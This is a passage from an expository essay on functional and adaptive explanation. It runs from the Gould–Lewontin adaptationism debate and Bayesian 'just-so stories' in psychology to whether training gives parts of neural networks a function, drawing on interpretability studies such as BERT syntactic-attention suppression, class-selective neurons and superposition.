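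| Selection without better adaptation | A mutation that doubles the number of eggs spreads, but no more young survive because food is limited |
| Good fit without selection | Genetically identical members of a coral colony grow into different shapes in different currents |
| Several equally good solutions | *Cerion* land snails have reached the same white, thick, squat shell in at least 12 ways |
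| Later use of an existing part | Artists put mosaics in spandrels |

Some of these alternatives make definite predictions. Chance tends to outweigh selection when the population size multiplied by the strength of selection is about 1 or less. For a gene that lowers fitness by 0.1% in a population of 500, the product is 0.5, so the gene could easily become established by chance. Even helpful mutations usually disappear. One that raises fitness by 1%, for example, has only about a 2% chance of spreading.

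Brain size is a good test of the side-effect explanation. Within a warm-blooded species, an adult twice as heavy as another typically has a brain between 15% and 32% heavier. Biologists, Gould among them, had looked for an adaptive reason for this pattern. But when experimenters selected mice for body size alone, a doubling of body weight came with an increase of about 27% in brain weight, which is within the usual range. The pattern therefore needs no separate explanation of what brains of that size are for.

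Gould, in *The Pattern of Life's History*, describes the paper as an attack on the idea that selection is responsible for every aspect of organisms' form, not on natural selection itself. In the mouse example, selection is involved but didn't act on the brain.

### Adaptive reasoning as a way to find hypotheses

The biologist Ernst Mayr agreed that many adaptive explanations had too little support, but he defended looking for them. *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?* (Mayr, 1983) argues that trying another hypothesis when the first one fails is normal in every science. Researchers studying how birds navigate investigated the sun, the stars, magnetism and smell in turn, and nobody accused them of telling stories.

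Mayr's main argument is that questions about function lead to discoveries. Asking why veins have valves helped William Harvey discover the circulation of the blood. Mayr adds that without such questions we would probably still not know what the thymus, the spleen or the pituitary gland does.

Harvey's work on the valves in the veins is a good example of how a functional question can lead to a mechanism, but it doesn't support stories about selection. Harvey worked in the seventeenth century, long before Darwin, and needed to know only what the valves contribute to the movement of blood. That contribution is their causal-role function, and Harvey could check it by pressing on a vein. Gould and Lewontin's objection is mostly to claims about selected effects, which concern the past and are much harder to check.

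Mayr also held that biologists should turn to chance only after every adaptive explanation has failed, because they can show that selection would favour a trait but can't prove that it arose by chance. This rule seems too lenient towards adaptive explanations. Showing that selection *would* favour a trait doesn't show that it *did*, and if biologists can always propose another adaptive explanation, they will never get to consider chance. Evidence about population size or linked growth can support the alternatives without first ruling out every adaptive explanation.

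Dennett gave a more general defence in *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology* (1983), where he compared adaptationist reasoning to predicting what an animal will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Both can go wrong when people use them carelessly, but Dennett thought that this was no fundamental objection to either. His reply is fair, but it leaves open how to recognise careless use.

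Part of this dispute comes from different ideas of what adaptationists believe. Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, separates three positions:

- Empirical adaptationism holds that selection is so powerful, and faces so few constraints, that biologists can largely predict and explain the results of evolution from selection alone.
- Explanatory adaptationism holds that the apparent design of organisms is the most important thing for biology to explain, and that selection explains it.
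- Methodological adaptationism holds that the best way to study organisms is to look for adaptation and good design.

None of these implies any of the others. Richard Dawkins, as Godfrey-Smith reads him, accepts the explanatory claim but can admit that most genetic change at the molecular level is random, because random change doesn't produce structures like eyes. Biologists could test the empirical claim by comparing selection-based models with other models of similar complexity, across many traits, to see which predict better.

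The methodological claim could be true even if the empirical one is false. Suppose developmental limits are common but hard to notice. A biologist who calculates the best possible design can then use the animal's departures from it as clues to those limits, much as astronomers used Uranus's departures from its predicted orbit to find Neptune. But this works only if biologists respond to a mismatch by looking for limits, and not just by proposing a new purpose for the trait.

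In *One Kind of Adaptationism*, Novick doubts that the three positions are as separate as they look, arguing that methodological adaptationism relies on the explanatory kind. A method is only as valuable as its goal. Looking for adaptations first may be a good way to find out which traits are adaptations, but it is the best way to study organisms in general only if identifying adaptations is the main goal. A biologist who wants to know which body forms development can produce would start somewhere else.

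This is persuasive as a claim about biology's priorities. But someone looking for a mechanism needs only a much more modest policy, which is to ask what a part might be for whenever the question suggests an experiment. The value of that policy depends on how well those experiments succeed, not on which question in biology is most important.

### From ancestral societies to Bayesian models

The same problem is harder for psychologists because minds leave no fossils. Evolutionary psychologists often explain present behaviour as an adaptation to the lives of hunter-gatherers. Downes (2015) argues in *Evolutionary Psychology, Adaptation and Design* that their approach is closest to explanatory adaptationism and is therefore a poor way to organise research on human behaviour.

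Chater and Oaksford share the interest in adaptation but reject stories about ancestral societies. They illustrate the difference with a version of the card task in which the rule is "if you drink beer, you must be over 18" and each card shows what a person is drinking or how old they are. Most participants correctly check the beer drinker and the person under 18, although they do badly when the rule is about letters and numbers. Some evolutionary psychologists attribute this to a mental module that evolved for reasoning about social rules. Chater and Oaksford reply that the drinking rule gives people a different goal. Someone who enforces a rule wants to catch violators, and only those two cards can reveal one.

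Both accounts predict the same choices, so the choices aren't evidence for one over the other. Chater and Oaksford's account has the advantage of needing no claims about prehistory. It does assume a goal for the participants, but an experimenter can change the goal and see whether people choose different cards.

Rational analysis is supposed to avoid just-so stories by relying on a measurable environment. In 2011, Matt Jones and Bradley Love argued that Bayesian models of the mind, many of which grew out of rational analysis, are often badly under-constrained because researchers ignore evidence about mental processes and seldom measure the environments that the models assume.

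*Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, by Bowers and Davis (2012), makes the charge more specific. A Bayesian model has three main ingredients: a prior, a likelihood (how probable the evidence would be under each hypothesis) and a utility function (how good each outcome is). Bowers and Davis argue that researchers adjust all three after seeing the data, so almost any behaviour can come out as optimal.

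Professional goalkeepers are an example of how researchers can adjust a utility function, their assumption about what people value, to fit behaviour. Goalkeepers save the most penalties when they wait to see where the ball is going, but they nearly always jump early. Michael Bar-Eli and colleagues proposed that they are optimising something other than saves, because conceding a goal feels worse to a goalkeeper who stood still than to one who jumped. This is plausible, but if goalkeepers had waited, researchers would have concluded that they were optimal with the ordinary goal of saving penalties. The explanation would be stronger if someone measured how bad each outcome feels to goalkeepers and used this to predict which of them jump early.

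Bowers and Davis partly accept the possible objection that other psychological models are just as adjustable, but reply that Bayesians often advertise their models as having fewer free choices. A model of what the mind ought to compute also makes no predictions about many things psychologists measure, such as response times or the effects of brain damage, so fewer results could show it to be wrong.

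### The case of the slow prior

The perception of speed provides a good test of the just-so story objection. Objects often seem to move more slowly when contrast is low, as in fog, which may be why drivers speed up in it. In 2002, Yair Weiss, Eero Simoncelli and Edward Adelson explained this with a Bayesian model in which they assumed that people expect objects to move slowly. When contrast is low, the eyes provide less reliable evidence, so this expectation has more influence on the speed people perceive.

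If the noise in the measurement follows a bell curve, the most probable speed satisfies

*v* = *m* + σ²*s*(*v*),

where *m* is the speed the eyes report and σ² is the variance of the noise. The last factor, *s*(*v*), is the slope at *v* of the logarithm of the prior. It is negative where people consider higher speeds less likely, and it then pulls the estimate down.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prior is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10 degrees per second, and the eyes measure a speed of 10. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, as it might on a clear day, the estimate is 9.6. If fog raises the noise's standard deviation to 5, the estimate drops to 8.0.

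Weiss and colleagues acknowledged that they had "no direct evidence" for the prior, either from measurements or from first principles, but said it could account for much of what people see. To match the size of the effects as well as their direction, they added a function relating actual contrast to perceived contrast. Bowers and Davis point out that the only reason for this function was that it improved the fit. They also doubt that an ideal observer would use one prior for both cars and falling leaves.

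So far the model looks like a reasonable guess that accounts for several illusions. It also yields the risky prediction that everything should look slower at low contrast, because its prior always falls with speed. In 2006, Peter Thompson and colleagues found that slow movement does look slower at low contrast, but that people often overestimate faster speeds. In the same year, Alan Stocker and Simoncelli replied that a Bayesian model could fit such results too if its prior rose again at high speeds, but they gave no independent reason to expect such a prior.

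This reply is easy because the equation lets a modeller give the prior whatever slope produces the error measured at each speed, as long as experimenters measure it at only one level of contrast. Any reasonably smooth pattern of errors would then count as optimal, as Bowers and Davis say.

But the modeller has less freedom once there are several levels of contrast, because the slope of the prior has to stay the same while σ² changes, and experimenters can estimate σ² independently by measuring how well people tell two similar speeds apart. A prior that rises at high speeds therefore predicts that fast objects will look faster as the evidence gets noisier. It also implies that people expect very fast movement more than moderately fast movement, which researchers could compare with recordings of what people see in daily life. The charge is right about how the modellers chose and defended the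 prior, but experiments could still show the revised model to be wrong.

### Whether the models describe mechanisms

Measuring the environment answers only part of the objection. In another 2006 study, Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked students questions such as how long a man will live if he is now 18, 39, 61, 83 or 96. They took the prior from real statistics, here on how long people live, and the students' answers were often close to the Bayesian ideal. Griffiths and Tenenbaum concluded that people don't rely on heuristics that ignore the prior.

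Michael Mozer and colleagues then fitted the data equally well with a model that used only two remembered cases for each answer. Bowers and Davis suggest an even simpler possibility, that students know people live to about 75, give that answer for anyone younger, and add a few years for anyone older. In later experiments by Stephan Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Michael Kalish, the Bayesian model did better than Mozer's, but Bowers and Davis object that nobody had compared it with more plausible rivals. The original result is good evidence that people's predictions suit their environment, but much weaker evidence about how people arrive at them.

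In 2012, Griffiths and three other Bayesian modellers replied that Bowers and Davis had misunderstood the approach. They said few researchers claim that people are optimal or that the brain literally carries out Bayesian calculations. In their view, Bayesian inference is a framework for explaining why people think as they do, and researchers test the individual models built within it.

Bowers and Davis answered that many Bayesians do appear to make both claims. In their original article, they quoted Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert, who wrote that nearly optimal behaviour makes it likely that the nervous system's algorithm supports Bayesian computations. Bowers and Davis added that if the models only explain what thinking is for, then many readers have missed the point and the models offer limited insight.

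The reply protects the framework but limits its use. If a good fit provides no evidence about the algorithm, then researchers can't use a Bayesian model by itself to work out what to look for in the brain. The model could still suggest an algorithm, as the push-down heuristic does, but researchers would have to test that suggestion separately.

Xue and Rahnev (2026), in *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition*, propose leaving the functional question to the existing models and asking separately whether people's algorithms apply Bayes' rule. A model counts as "explicit-Bayes" if it uses the rule, even with a prior that doesn't match the environment. For each task, researchers would compare such models with ones that don't use the rule.

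Judgements of confidence are a promising source of evidence, because an ideal observer's confidence is the probability of being right. In the earlier example, the bars average 10 cm long in category A and 12 cm in category B, so a bar that looks 12 cm long is 1 cm beyond the cut-off. If the combined spread of lengths and perceptual noise is 1 cm, that bar has an 88% chance of belonging to B. If poor light raises the spread to 2 cm, the chance falls to 62% for the same apparent length. An observer who applies Bayes' rule should therefore be less confident in poor light, whereas one who goes only by the distance from the cut-off will be equally confident in both conditions.

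Xue and Rahnev report that comparisons of this general kind, including some of their own, have favoured models based on the strength of the evidence over those that use Bayes' rule. They call the findings preliminary. Because some pairs of models also make identical predictions in simple experiments, Xue and Rahnev recommend varying several things at once. For instance, combining four base rates, four reward schemes and four levels of contrast would give 64 conditions.

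The proposal makes one claim testable by narrowing it. Some algorithms that approximate Bayesian answers by sampling don't count as explicit-Bayes. Repeated failures of the hypothesis would therefore show that people don't apply the rule itself, but they might still approximate it. Xue and Rahnev note that such failures wouldn't refute the functional models either, although the models would become much less useful as descriptions of mechanisms.

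### Why explanations by purpose are convincing

People don't accept every story about what something is for. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld's *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding* describes experiments from 2006 in which Tania Lombrozo and Susan Carey gave adults short descriptions of how something came about and asked whether a functional explanation was acceptable. The researchers varied the causal history and asked what would have happened if things had been different.

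Participants accepted an explanation by purpose only if they thought the purpose had helped cause what was being explained. For example, to accept that fawns have spots in order to hide from predators, someone has to believe that fawns probably wouldn't have spots if spots didn't hide them. This is close to the idea of a selected-effect function, because the camouflage that spots gave earlier fawns explains why fawns have spots now.

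People also seem to accept mistaken claims about purpose because they already believe in a cause that could have acted on that purpose. Deborah Kelemen and Cara DiYanni found that children were more willing to accept that the first thunderstorm happened in order to give the earth water if they thought someone or something had made it. Adults who believe in a Gaia-like force are likewise more willing to accept that water condenses in order to moisten the air.

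This may help to explain why adaptive stories are so persuasive to biologists and psychologists. They know that selection has shaped many traits, so when someone proposes a use for another trait, they can easily supply the missing history themselves. Lombrozo and Carey did not test this on scientists, but their question is useful for any functional explanation: would the trait still be there if it had never had this effect?

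### Telling a hypothesis from a story

The most useful safeguard is to measure the environment without looking at the behaviour to be explained. Lael Schooler did this by counting newspaper headlines, whereas Weiss and colleagues had no measurements of how fast things move. The same check could support an explanation that Bowers and Davis regard as too flexible. People are more willing to accept a treatment with an 80% survival rate than one with a 20% death rate, although the two rates are equivalent. Craig McKenzie argued that this is sensible, because a doctor who mentions survival is usually recommending the treatment. Researchers could test this by recording how doctors describe treatments they favour and treatments they don't. If doctors described both in the same way, that would be evidence against McKenzie's account.

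Researchers also need to name the alternative explanations and work out where their predictions differ. At least one alternative should be that the trait has no purpose of its own, since comparing two adaptive explanations can't show that both are wrong. Barash needed only a few more males to distinguish the infidelity explanation from the familiarity one. For a claim about mechanisms, the alternatives should include simple rules that would produce nearly the same behaviour, such as the students' possible rule about living to 75.

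A hypothesis is more credible when it predicts something that nobody used in forming it. Mayr describes Robert Traub's work on fleas, whose bristles and spines often match the hair of their hosts. Unrelated fleas on the same kind of host have often evolved similar bristles, so common ancestry is an unlikely explanation. Traub wrote that one could glance at a new species of flea and correctly describe some features of its host.

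Researchers should also decide in advance which result would count against the hypothesis. Mayr observes that if fleas on similar hosts had different bristles, this could mean either that selection had not shaped the bristles or that there are several good ways to hold on to hair. A researcher who chooses between these explanations only after seeing the fleas can always choose the one that saves the hypothesis.

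Gould and Lewontin retell an anecdote about the philosopher Herbert Spencer, who visited Francis Galton's laboratory to have his fingerprints taken. Galton mentioned that nobody knew how the patterns arose, although researchers had dissected the fingers of unborn children to find out. Spencer said the researchers should have started with what the ridges are for. He reasoned that the ridges protect the delicate openings of the sweat glands, which must therefore lie in the valleys between them. Galton replied that the argument was beautiful and deserved to be true, but that the glands open along the tops of the ridges.

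## Whether training gives the parts of a network a function

Someone who trains a network can save a copy every thousand steps and look up what each part was doing at the time, whereas someone who proposes a purpose for fingerprints has to guess how skin evolved. That should make it easier to find out whether a part of a network is there because of what it does. In one sense an attention head is there because an engineer put it in the architecture, but this doesn't explain why one head attends from verbs to their objects and another from nouns to their adjectives. The explanation has to come from training, and the usefulness of the behaviour may or may not be part of it.

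### Being there because of an effect

In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. Cummins objected that a heart can't pump until it exists, so pumping can't explain its existence. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* addresses this objection in defence of the selected-effects account. The usual answer is that hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped. Justin Garson gives the example of zebras, whose stripes seem to deter biting flies and so helped earlier striped zebras leave more offspring.

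Karen Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991) defends the selected-effect account for biological traits. Ruth Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) gives two ways an item can have a function. In the first, the item is a copy of earlier items that had some effect, and it exists partly because they had that effect. In the second, a device whose function is to bring about an effect produces the item as a means to that effect, which gives the item a derived function.

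Both versions allow a part to have a function it can't perform. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, whereas on Cummins's account a part's function must be something it can do. Similarly, if compressing a network ruins a head that used to copy names, the selected-effect account lets us say that the head no longer performs its function.

Garson thinks Millikan's emphasis on copying is too narrow. Neurons don't reproduce, but one neuron may outlast others because of what it does. An infant may keep using a piercing cry because it brings a parent more often than a softer cry does. In Garson's version, a function is an activity that caused a trait to reproduce or persist better than others in a population.

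Two recent philosophy papers treat training as doing for a language model what selection or learning does for an animal. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the loss. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) adopts Nicholas Shea's proposal that a kind of outcome counts as success if it helped to create or reinforce the system's disposition to produce it.

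### Gradient descent and natural selection

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the basic training rule as

θ(*t* + 1) = θ(*t*) − η∇*L*(θ(*t*)).

θ is the list of all the weights, *L* is the loss and η is the learning rate. ∇*L* lists each weight's slope, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. Each weight moves because of its own effect on the loss. Suppose a network has only two weights, with slopes of 3 and −1, and η is 0.01. The first weight falls by 0.03 and the second rises by 0.01. For steps this small, the loss falls by about 3 × 0.03 + 1 × 0.01 = 0.10, and nine tenths of that improvement comes from the first weight.

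The most awkward difference between training and natural selection is that training usually adjusts a single network, while selection needs a population, such as zebras with and without stripes. Garson requires a population to exclude cases like rocks on a beach. Hard rocks outlast soft ones because they are hard, yet nobody thinks their hardness is for resisting erosion. Garson originally excluded them on the grounds that the rocks don't affect one another's chances of lasting, but critics replied that rocks in a tumbler do.

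Training calculates which small change to the network would help and makes that change. It doesn't try out rival versions of a head and keep the best. One could still treat the heads as a population, since they affect how one another develop. Once one head copies names well, there is little benefit in another head learning to do the same. But training doesn't discard the other head. David Buller calls theories of function "strong" if they require selection over alternatives, and on a strong theory it's doubtful that any head has a selected-effect function.

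This seems to matter less for explanation than for the definition. Philosophers brought in selection to show how a thing's effect could help explain why the thing is there. In gradient descent, the effect on the loss enters directly into the calculation that changes the weights. Once a head is useful, weakening it would raise the loss, so further training tends to restore it. The head persists because of what it does, which is what "there because of its effect" was supposed to mean. Anyone who insists on a population can still use Millikan's derived functions, since people designed the training algorithm to lower the loss and it does so by producing heads that help. The philosopher Brandon Conley suggests the same for synapses, whose functions could derive from the evolved process that prunes them.

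The other differences affect how easily researchers can identify a function:

- Mutations arise whether or not they would be useful, while gradient steps go in a useful direction. Chance still has a role in training, through the random starting weights and the order of the data.
- Training changes all the weights together, after calculating each slope as if the others stayed put. Sexual reproduction also tries a gene in many different bodies, whereas a head only ever has to work in one network. It may be useful mainly because it cancels another head's errors.
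- Training has an explicit objective, but the objective concerns the predictions of the whole network and assigns no job to any part. Later training on other objectives could also give the same part conflicting functions. Garson accepts such conflicts in animals, for example when a reward system that evolved for pursuing food learns to pursue cocaine.
- Researchers can record the whole history, including every weight and every gradient. In practice, Saphra told Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), companies rarely share copies from the middle of training, and it is rarer still to see more than one training run of a large model.

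### Four test cases

The causal-role and selected-effect accounts agree about most useful parts of a trained network, but they can disagree when a part's past and present effects differ.

| Part of a network | Causal-role account | Selected-effect account |
|---|---|---|
| Helped early in training and is now idle | No function now | Function in the past, and perhaps still |
| Helps only on inputs that were absent from training | Function in handling those inputs | No function of helping there, unless a more general description of its past effect covers it |
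| By-product that training never penalised | Function only if it contributes to a capacity that someone wants to explain | No function |
| Part of a network that got identical weights by chance | Same function as in the trained network | No function |

A real network provides an example of the idle part. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, studied an image classifier containing neurons that respond mostly to one class of picture, such as cats. They measured a neuron's selectivity by taking its average response to the class it responds to most strongly, subtracting its average response to the rest, and dividing by the sum of the two averages. A neuron with averages of 3 and 1 scores 0.5. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch (one pass through the training pictures), then fell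 over the next few.

Removing the selective neurons did more damage early in training than later, but removing random neurons did more damage throughout. When Ranadive's group penalised selectivity from the start, the network ended up significantly less accurate, whereas waiting five epochs before penalising it hardly changed accuracy. The drop in accuracy contradicts Saphra's statement to Quanta Magazine that preventing such neurons from developing improves a network, though earlier experiments on smaller networks sometimes showed an improvement.

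In *Sex and Death*, Sterelny and Griffiths (1999) similarly describe the human appendix as an adaptation that is no longer useful. Whether such a part still has a function depends on the version of the selected-effect account. "Modern History" versions require that selection favoured the effect recently. *The Continuing Usefulness Account of Proper Function* objects that selection may not have acted recently on many traits that obviously have functions, perhaps because no variants were left to select against. It instead requires selection at some time followed by continued usefulness, and an idle neuron meets neither this requirement nor the "Modern History" one.

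Idle parts can also last a long time. Many training methods shrink every weight slightly at each step, a process called weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay setting of 0.01, an unused weight loses a millionth of its size per step, so it would take about 690,000 steps to halve.

For the part that helps only on new inputs, suppose a network learns to add numbers of up to five digits, and the units that carry digits also work for numbers of ten digits. Sterelny and Griffiths give the similar example of reading, which is very useful to modern humans although we didn't evolve for it. Training can't have shaped the units by their effect on ten-digit sums, because it never included any. But perhaps it favoured them for carrying digits, which they still do in longer sums. A similar problem arises with toads, which snap at small, dark, moving things that are mostly flies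 where toads live. It's unclear whether selection favoured detecting flies or detecting small, dark, moving things. A complete record of training wouldn't settle whether the network's units were favoured for carrying digits in general or only in numbers of up to five digits, because both descriptions fit every sum in the record.

A group of units that detects French might also respond to Latin, even though the training text contains too little Latin for this to matter. The response to Latin would be a by-product. Such side effects may be common, because networks can store more features than they have units, which is called superposition. On the causal-role account, responding to Latin, like the heart's thump, is a function only relative to a capacity we want to explain, in this case recognizing Latin. On the selected-effect account, it isn't a function, because it never affected the weights.

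The chance network comes from a thought experiment of Millikan's, in which scattered molecules form an exact double of a person by chance. Millikan holds that the double's heart has no proper function because it has the wrong history. A chance copy of a network is almost as unlikely, since even 100 weights of 16 bits each allow more than 10^481 combinations. But copying a trained network's file passes on its functions, since the new network resembles the old one because the old one worked.

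*Teleological Functions* defends a third view, the goal-contribution account, which defines functions as regular contributions to the goals of organisms. This account avoids the result, which may seem odd, that two identical networks could differ in function. The chance network's parts would acquire functions as soon as people found the network useful. This definition suits engineers well, but it doesn't explain how a part came to be there. That explanation requires the network's history, and no examination of the finished weights could distinguish the trained network from its chance double.

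### Explanations that leave out training

Naomi Saphra's essay *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) argues that many explanations of language models are just-so stories, because researchers propose them without checking how the behaviour developed. She compares them to the belief, held by Europeans for centuries, that a bird with a cuckoo's egg in her nest was pleased to have such an honoured guest. Knowing how the cuckoo's behaviour evolved makes it clear that the host bird is a victim. Similarly, a pattern in a model that looks essential might be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or a side effect of training.

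Intervening on the finished model only partly solves the problem. When a researcher switches off a unit, the rest of the network receives activations unlike any that occurred in training. The network may break down for that reason, even if the unit had no important role.

Saphra proposes repeating each analysis on copies of the model saved during training, and the essay gives an example from Saphra's own work. Text classifiers trained from different random starts had formed clusters that generalised differently. Saphra and colleagues suspected that training could get stuck in one cluster or another, but the worse cluster might have contained slower runs that would later move to the better one. By looking at several saved copies, they found that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it, although some others moved to the better cluster.

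Saphra concedes that watching training isn't enough to establish a cause. That requires an intervention, just as biologists who study antibiotic resistance have to expose bacteria to antibiotics. Saphra also concedes that some claims need no history. For example, a researcher can establish that a neuron responds to a certain property by examining the finished model. Saphra compares this with organs whose purpose was obvious even to ancient people, since "eyes see, hearts pump blood, and brains are refrigerators". The joke about brains shows that a purpose that seems obvious can be wrong.

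These concessions leave a narrower but better argument than the essay's title suggests. To show what causal role a part plays in the finished model, researchers need good interventions but not the part's history. They do need that history to show that training produced the part because of that role.

### Suppressing syntactic attention

Saphra and colleagues put the proposal into practice in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv et al., 2023). They trained versions of BERT, which learns by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. Trained BERT models contain attention heads that specialise in grammatical relations. In "the bird builds ugly nests", one head may link "nests" to "ugly" and another may link "nests" to "builds". The paper calls this syntactic attention structure. To measure it, the researchers picked the best head for each type of relation and counted how often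 its strongest link led to the right word.

They measured grammatical ability separately, with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. For example, a model should assign a higher probability to "These patients do respect themselves" than to the same sentence ending in "himself". Guessing would score 50%.

In ordinary training, syntactic attention appeared abruptly at around 20,000 steps. The loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, and the grammar score jumped just after the attention score levelled off. This order suggests that grammatical ability depends on the attention structure, but something else could have caused both.

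The researchers therefore changed the training objective to

*L* = *L*(prediction) + λ Σ γ(*i*, *j*),

where the sum covers all pairs of grammatically related words. The term γ adds the strongest attention that any head pays from one word to the other and the strongest in the opposite direction. If these are 0.6 and 0.3, γ is 0.9. A positive λ penalises such attention and a negative λ rewards it. The results below are averages over three runs.

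| Syntactic attention during training | Loss at 100,000 steps | Grammar score | Loss at 300,000 steps | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

Suppressing the structure throughout training damaged both prediction and grammar. But at 100,000 steps, the suppressed models still predicted words better than the rewarded ones, even though they were worse at grammar. After 300,000 steps, the suppressed models predicted words about as well as ordinary models had at 100,000, yet scored 12 points lower on grammar. So their trouble with grammar doesn't just reflect worse prediction overall. With only three runs per condition, though, the size of the gap is uncertain.

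Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for grammatical capabilities. This seems too strong, because models without it still scored well above chance, and the researchers say that models eventually find other ways to represent some of those capabilities. They also acknowledge that the penalty may affect something closely related to syntactic attention. One candidate is attention to nearby words, since grammatically related words are often close together and the suppressed models did pay less attention to nearby words. A useful control would penalise attention to nearby words that have no direct grammatical relation.

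When the structure was suppressed for only 3,000 steps, models then developed it faster and more strongly than usual. They also had a slightly lower loss at 100,000 steps, but this advantage was gone by 300,000. The researchers had chosen to suppress the structure for 3,000 steps because that gave the best loss at 100,000.

When the researchers suppressed syntactic attention for longer, the loss began to fall quickly at around 6,000 steps as the models learned an alternative strategy, apparently one that uses words from further away. If the researchers lifted the penalty after this change, the usual jump in syntactic attention never occurred. Lifting it during the change produced the worst models. Syntactic attention therefore seems to compete with another useful strategy, and whichever develops first can prevent the other from developing.

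The experiment shows more about what the structure does than about why it forms. The grammar score rose only after the structure was in place, so training probably didn't build the heads for the abilities this score measures. The loss fell at the same time as the structure formed, so the heads more likely formed because they helped to predict words in general. To test this, researchers could train a model on text in which related words are no better than other words as clues to a hidden word. If the heads still appeared, their usefulness for prediction wouldn't explain them. The same pattern of attention has a different explanation in the models that Chen's group rewarded, because training favoured the pattern itself.

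### What the finished model would suggest

In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra compares this research with the study of an African bird, the tawny-flanked prinia, whose eggs have markings unique to each female. European naturalists assumed the markings were camouflage. Charles Swynnerton suggested instead that they work as signatures that help a prinia recognise eggs a cuckoo finch has laid in her nest. Saphra sorts the evidence by its type and by whether it comes from a single point in time or from the course of development.

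| Evidence | Egg markings | Syntactic attention |
|---|---|---|
| Observation at one time | Speckled eggs look hard to see in a nest | Finished models have syntactic heads and handle grammar |
| Correlation at one time | The parasites' favourite hosts have more individual markings than other birds | Across 25 finished models, the structure doesn't correlate with loss or grammar |
| Intervention at one time | None given | Removing syntactic heads does more harm than removing others |
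| Observation over development | Markings are more elaborate on continents where parasites have a longer history | The grammar score jumps just after the structure forms |
| Intervention over development | Species that spread to islands without parasites gradually lose their markings | Suppressing the structure in training lowers the grammar score |

The island birds provide evidence about selected effects in particular, because they show what happens to the markings when there are no parasites to detect. The comparison between continents is weaker evidence because it involves different species in different places, which is more like comparing separate training runs than comparing several copies from one run.

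Someone who studied only fully trained BERT models could easily have misjudged whether syntactic attention matters for grammar. Comparing the 25 models suggests that it has nothing to do with grammar. But as Saphra notes, all of them may have had enough syntactic attention that the differences didn't matter, just as comparing well-fed people wouldn't show whether people need food. Removing the heads suggests that they are important, but the same damage could occur if they were vestigial and other parts had come to depend on their output. A fully trained model also wouldn't show that a rival strategy could have taken over at 6,000 steps.

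The suppression experiment shows that a model which never develops the structure is worse at grammar, but the structure might have been needed only while other parts were forming, as the selective neurons in the image classifier were. To learn whether a finished model uses the heads to choose between "themselves" and "himself", a researcher still has to intervene on that model's heads.

### Toward a theory of why mechanisms form

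Experiments like this one examine one structure at a time. Simon and colleagues call for a general theory of training, which they name "learning mechanics". They hope it will be the physics of deep learning, with mechanistic interpretability as its biology. They argue that the training process is fully visible but hard to understand because it is complex. They want a theory that starts from the training rule and makes numerical predictions that experiments can refute.

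One of their reasons for optimism is that mathematicians can solve some simple cases, including networks without non-linear steps. The smallest interesting one multiplies its input by a weight *a* and then by a weight *b*. Suppose it has to learn to leave its input unchanged, so the product *ab* should be 1, and the loss is (1 − *ab*)²/2. The training rule then adds η(1 − *ab*)*b* to *a* and η(1 − *ab*)*a* to *b*. When both weights are close to zero, they grow slowly, because changing one affects the output only in proportion to the other. If both start at 0.01 and η is 0.1, the product is 0.03 after 30 steps and 0.93 after 60.

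The network seems to learn all at once even though the rule never changes. Something similar may explain why some structures in larger networks appear suddenly, if their parts are useful only together. Nobody has shown that this is why syntactic attention appears abruptly in BERT, and Chen and colleagues mention that such jumps might disappear with better training settings.

Simon and colleagues expect their theory to describe mostly coarse, aggregate features of a network, as the physics of gases describes pressure without following each molecule. It might explain why networks tend to learn simple strategies first and how much time a competing strategy has to establish itself, but not why a particular head came to link verbs with their objects.

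## Adaptive explanations of neural networks put to the test

Some networks get every training example right early on but start to get new examples right only much later, which researchers call grokking. In double descent, networks do better on new examples as they get larger, then worse, then better again. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, offer a theory that covers both. They round every weight in a network to the nearest whole number and count the primes. In their experiments, the count closely tracks performance on new examples in both cases. They suggest that training may subtly favour prime-valued weights because of hidden arithmetic symmetries in the data.

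The theory is a parody, and they explain why the count works. Neither 0 nor 1 is prime, so small weights never count. In the grokking network, the weights start close to zero and grow late in training, when performance on new examples also improves. In double descent, the larger networks have more weights to count. The prime count therefore reflects only the size and number of the weights. An intervention would quickly expose the theory, since changing a weight from 1.51 to 1.49 removes a prime but should barely change the network's answers.

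Jeffares and van der Schaar object to explanations that are built around one surprising result and imply nothing about any other. Their parody fits the data on two different phenomena, which some serious explanations cannot do. But there is no rival explanation to test it against, and it makes no sensible prediction about anything else. Researchers have put explanations by purpose to harder tests in studies of neurons that respond to unrelated things, grid-like cells in networks that track position, and false statements by language models.

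### Sharing neurons to save space

Many neurons in trained networks respond to several unrelated things, such as dogs and aeroplanes. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. They make it hard to explain a network one neuron at a time. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that attention heads are no easier to interpret.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain such neurons as a way to save space. Suppose a network has a single number to store two features, each either 0 or 1. It could store the first and always guess the average for the second. Or it could store the first minus the second, and read a positive result as the first feature and a negative result as the second. The second method fails only when both features are present, because they cancel out.

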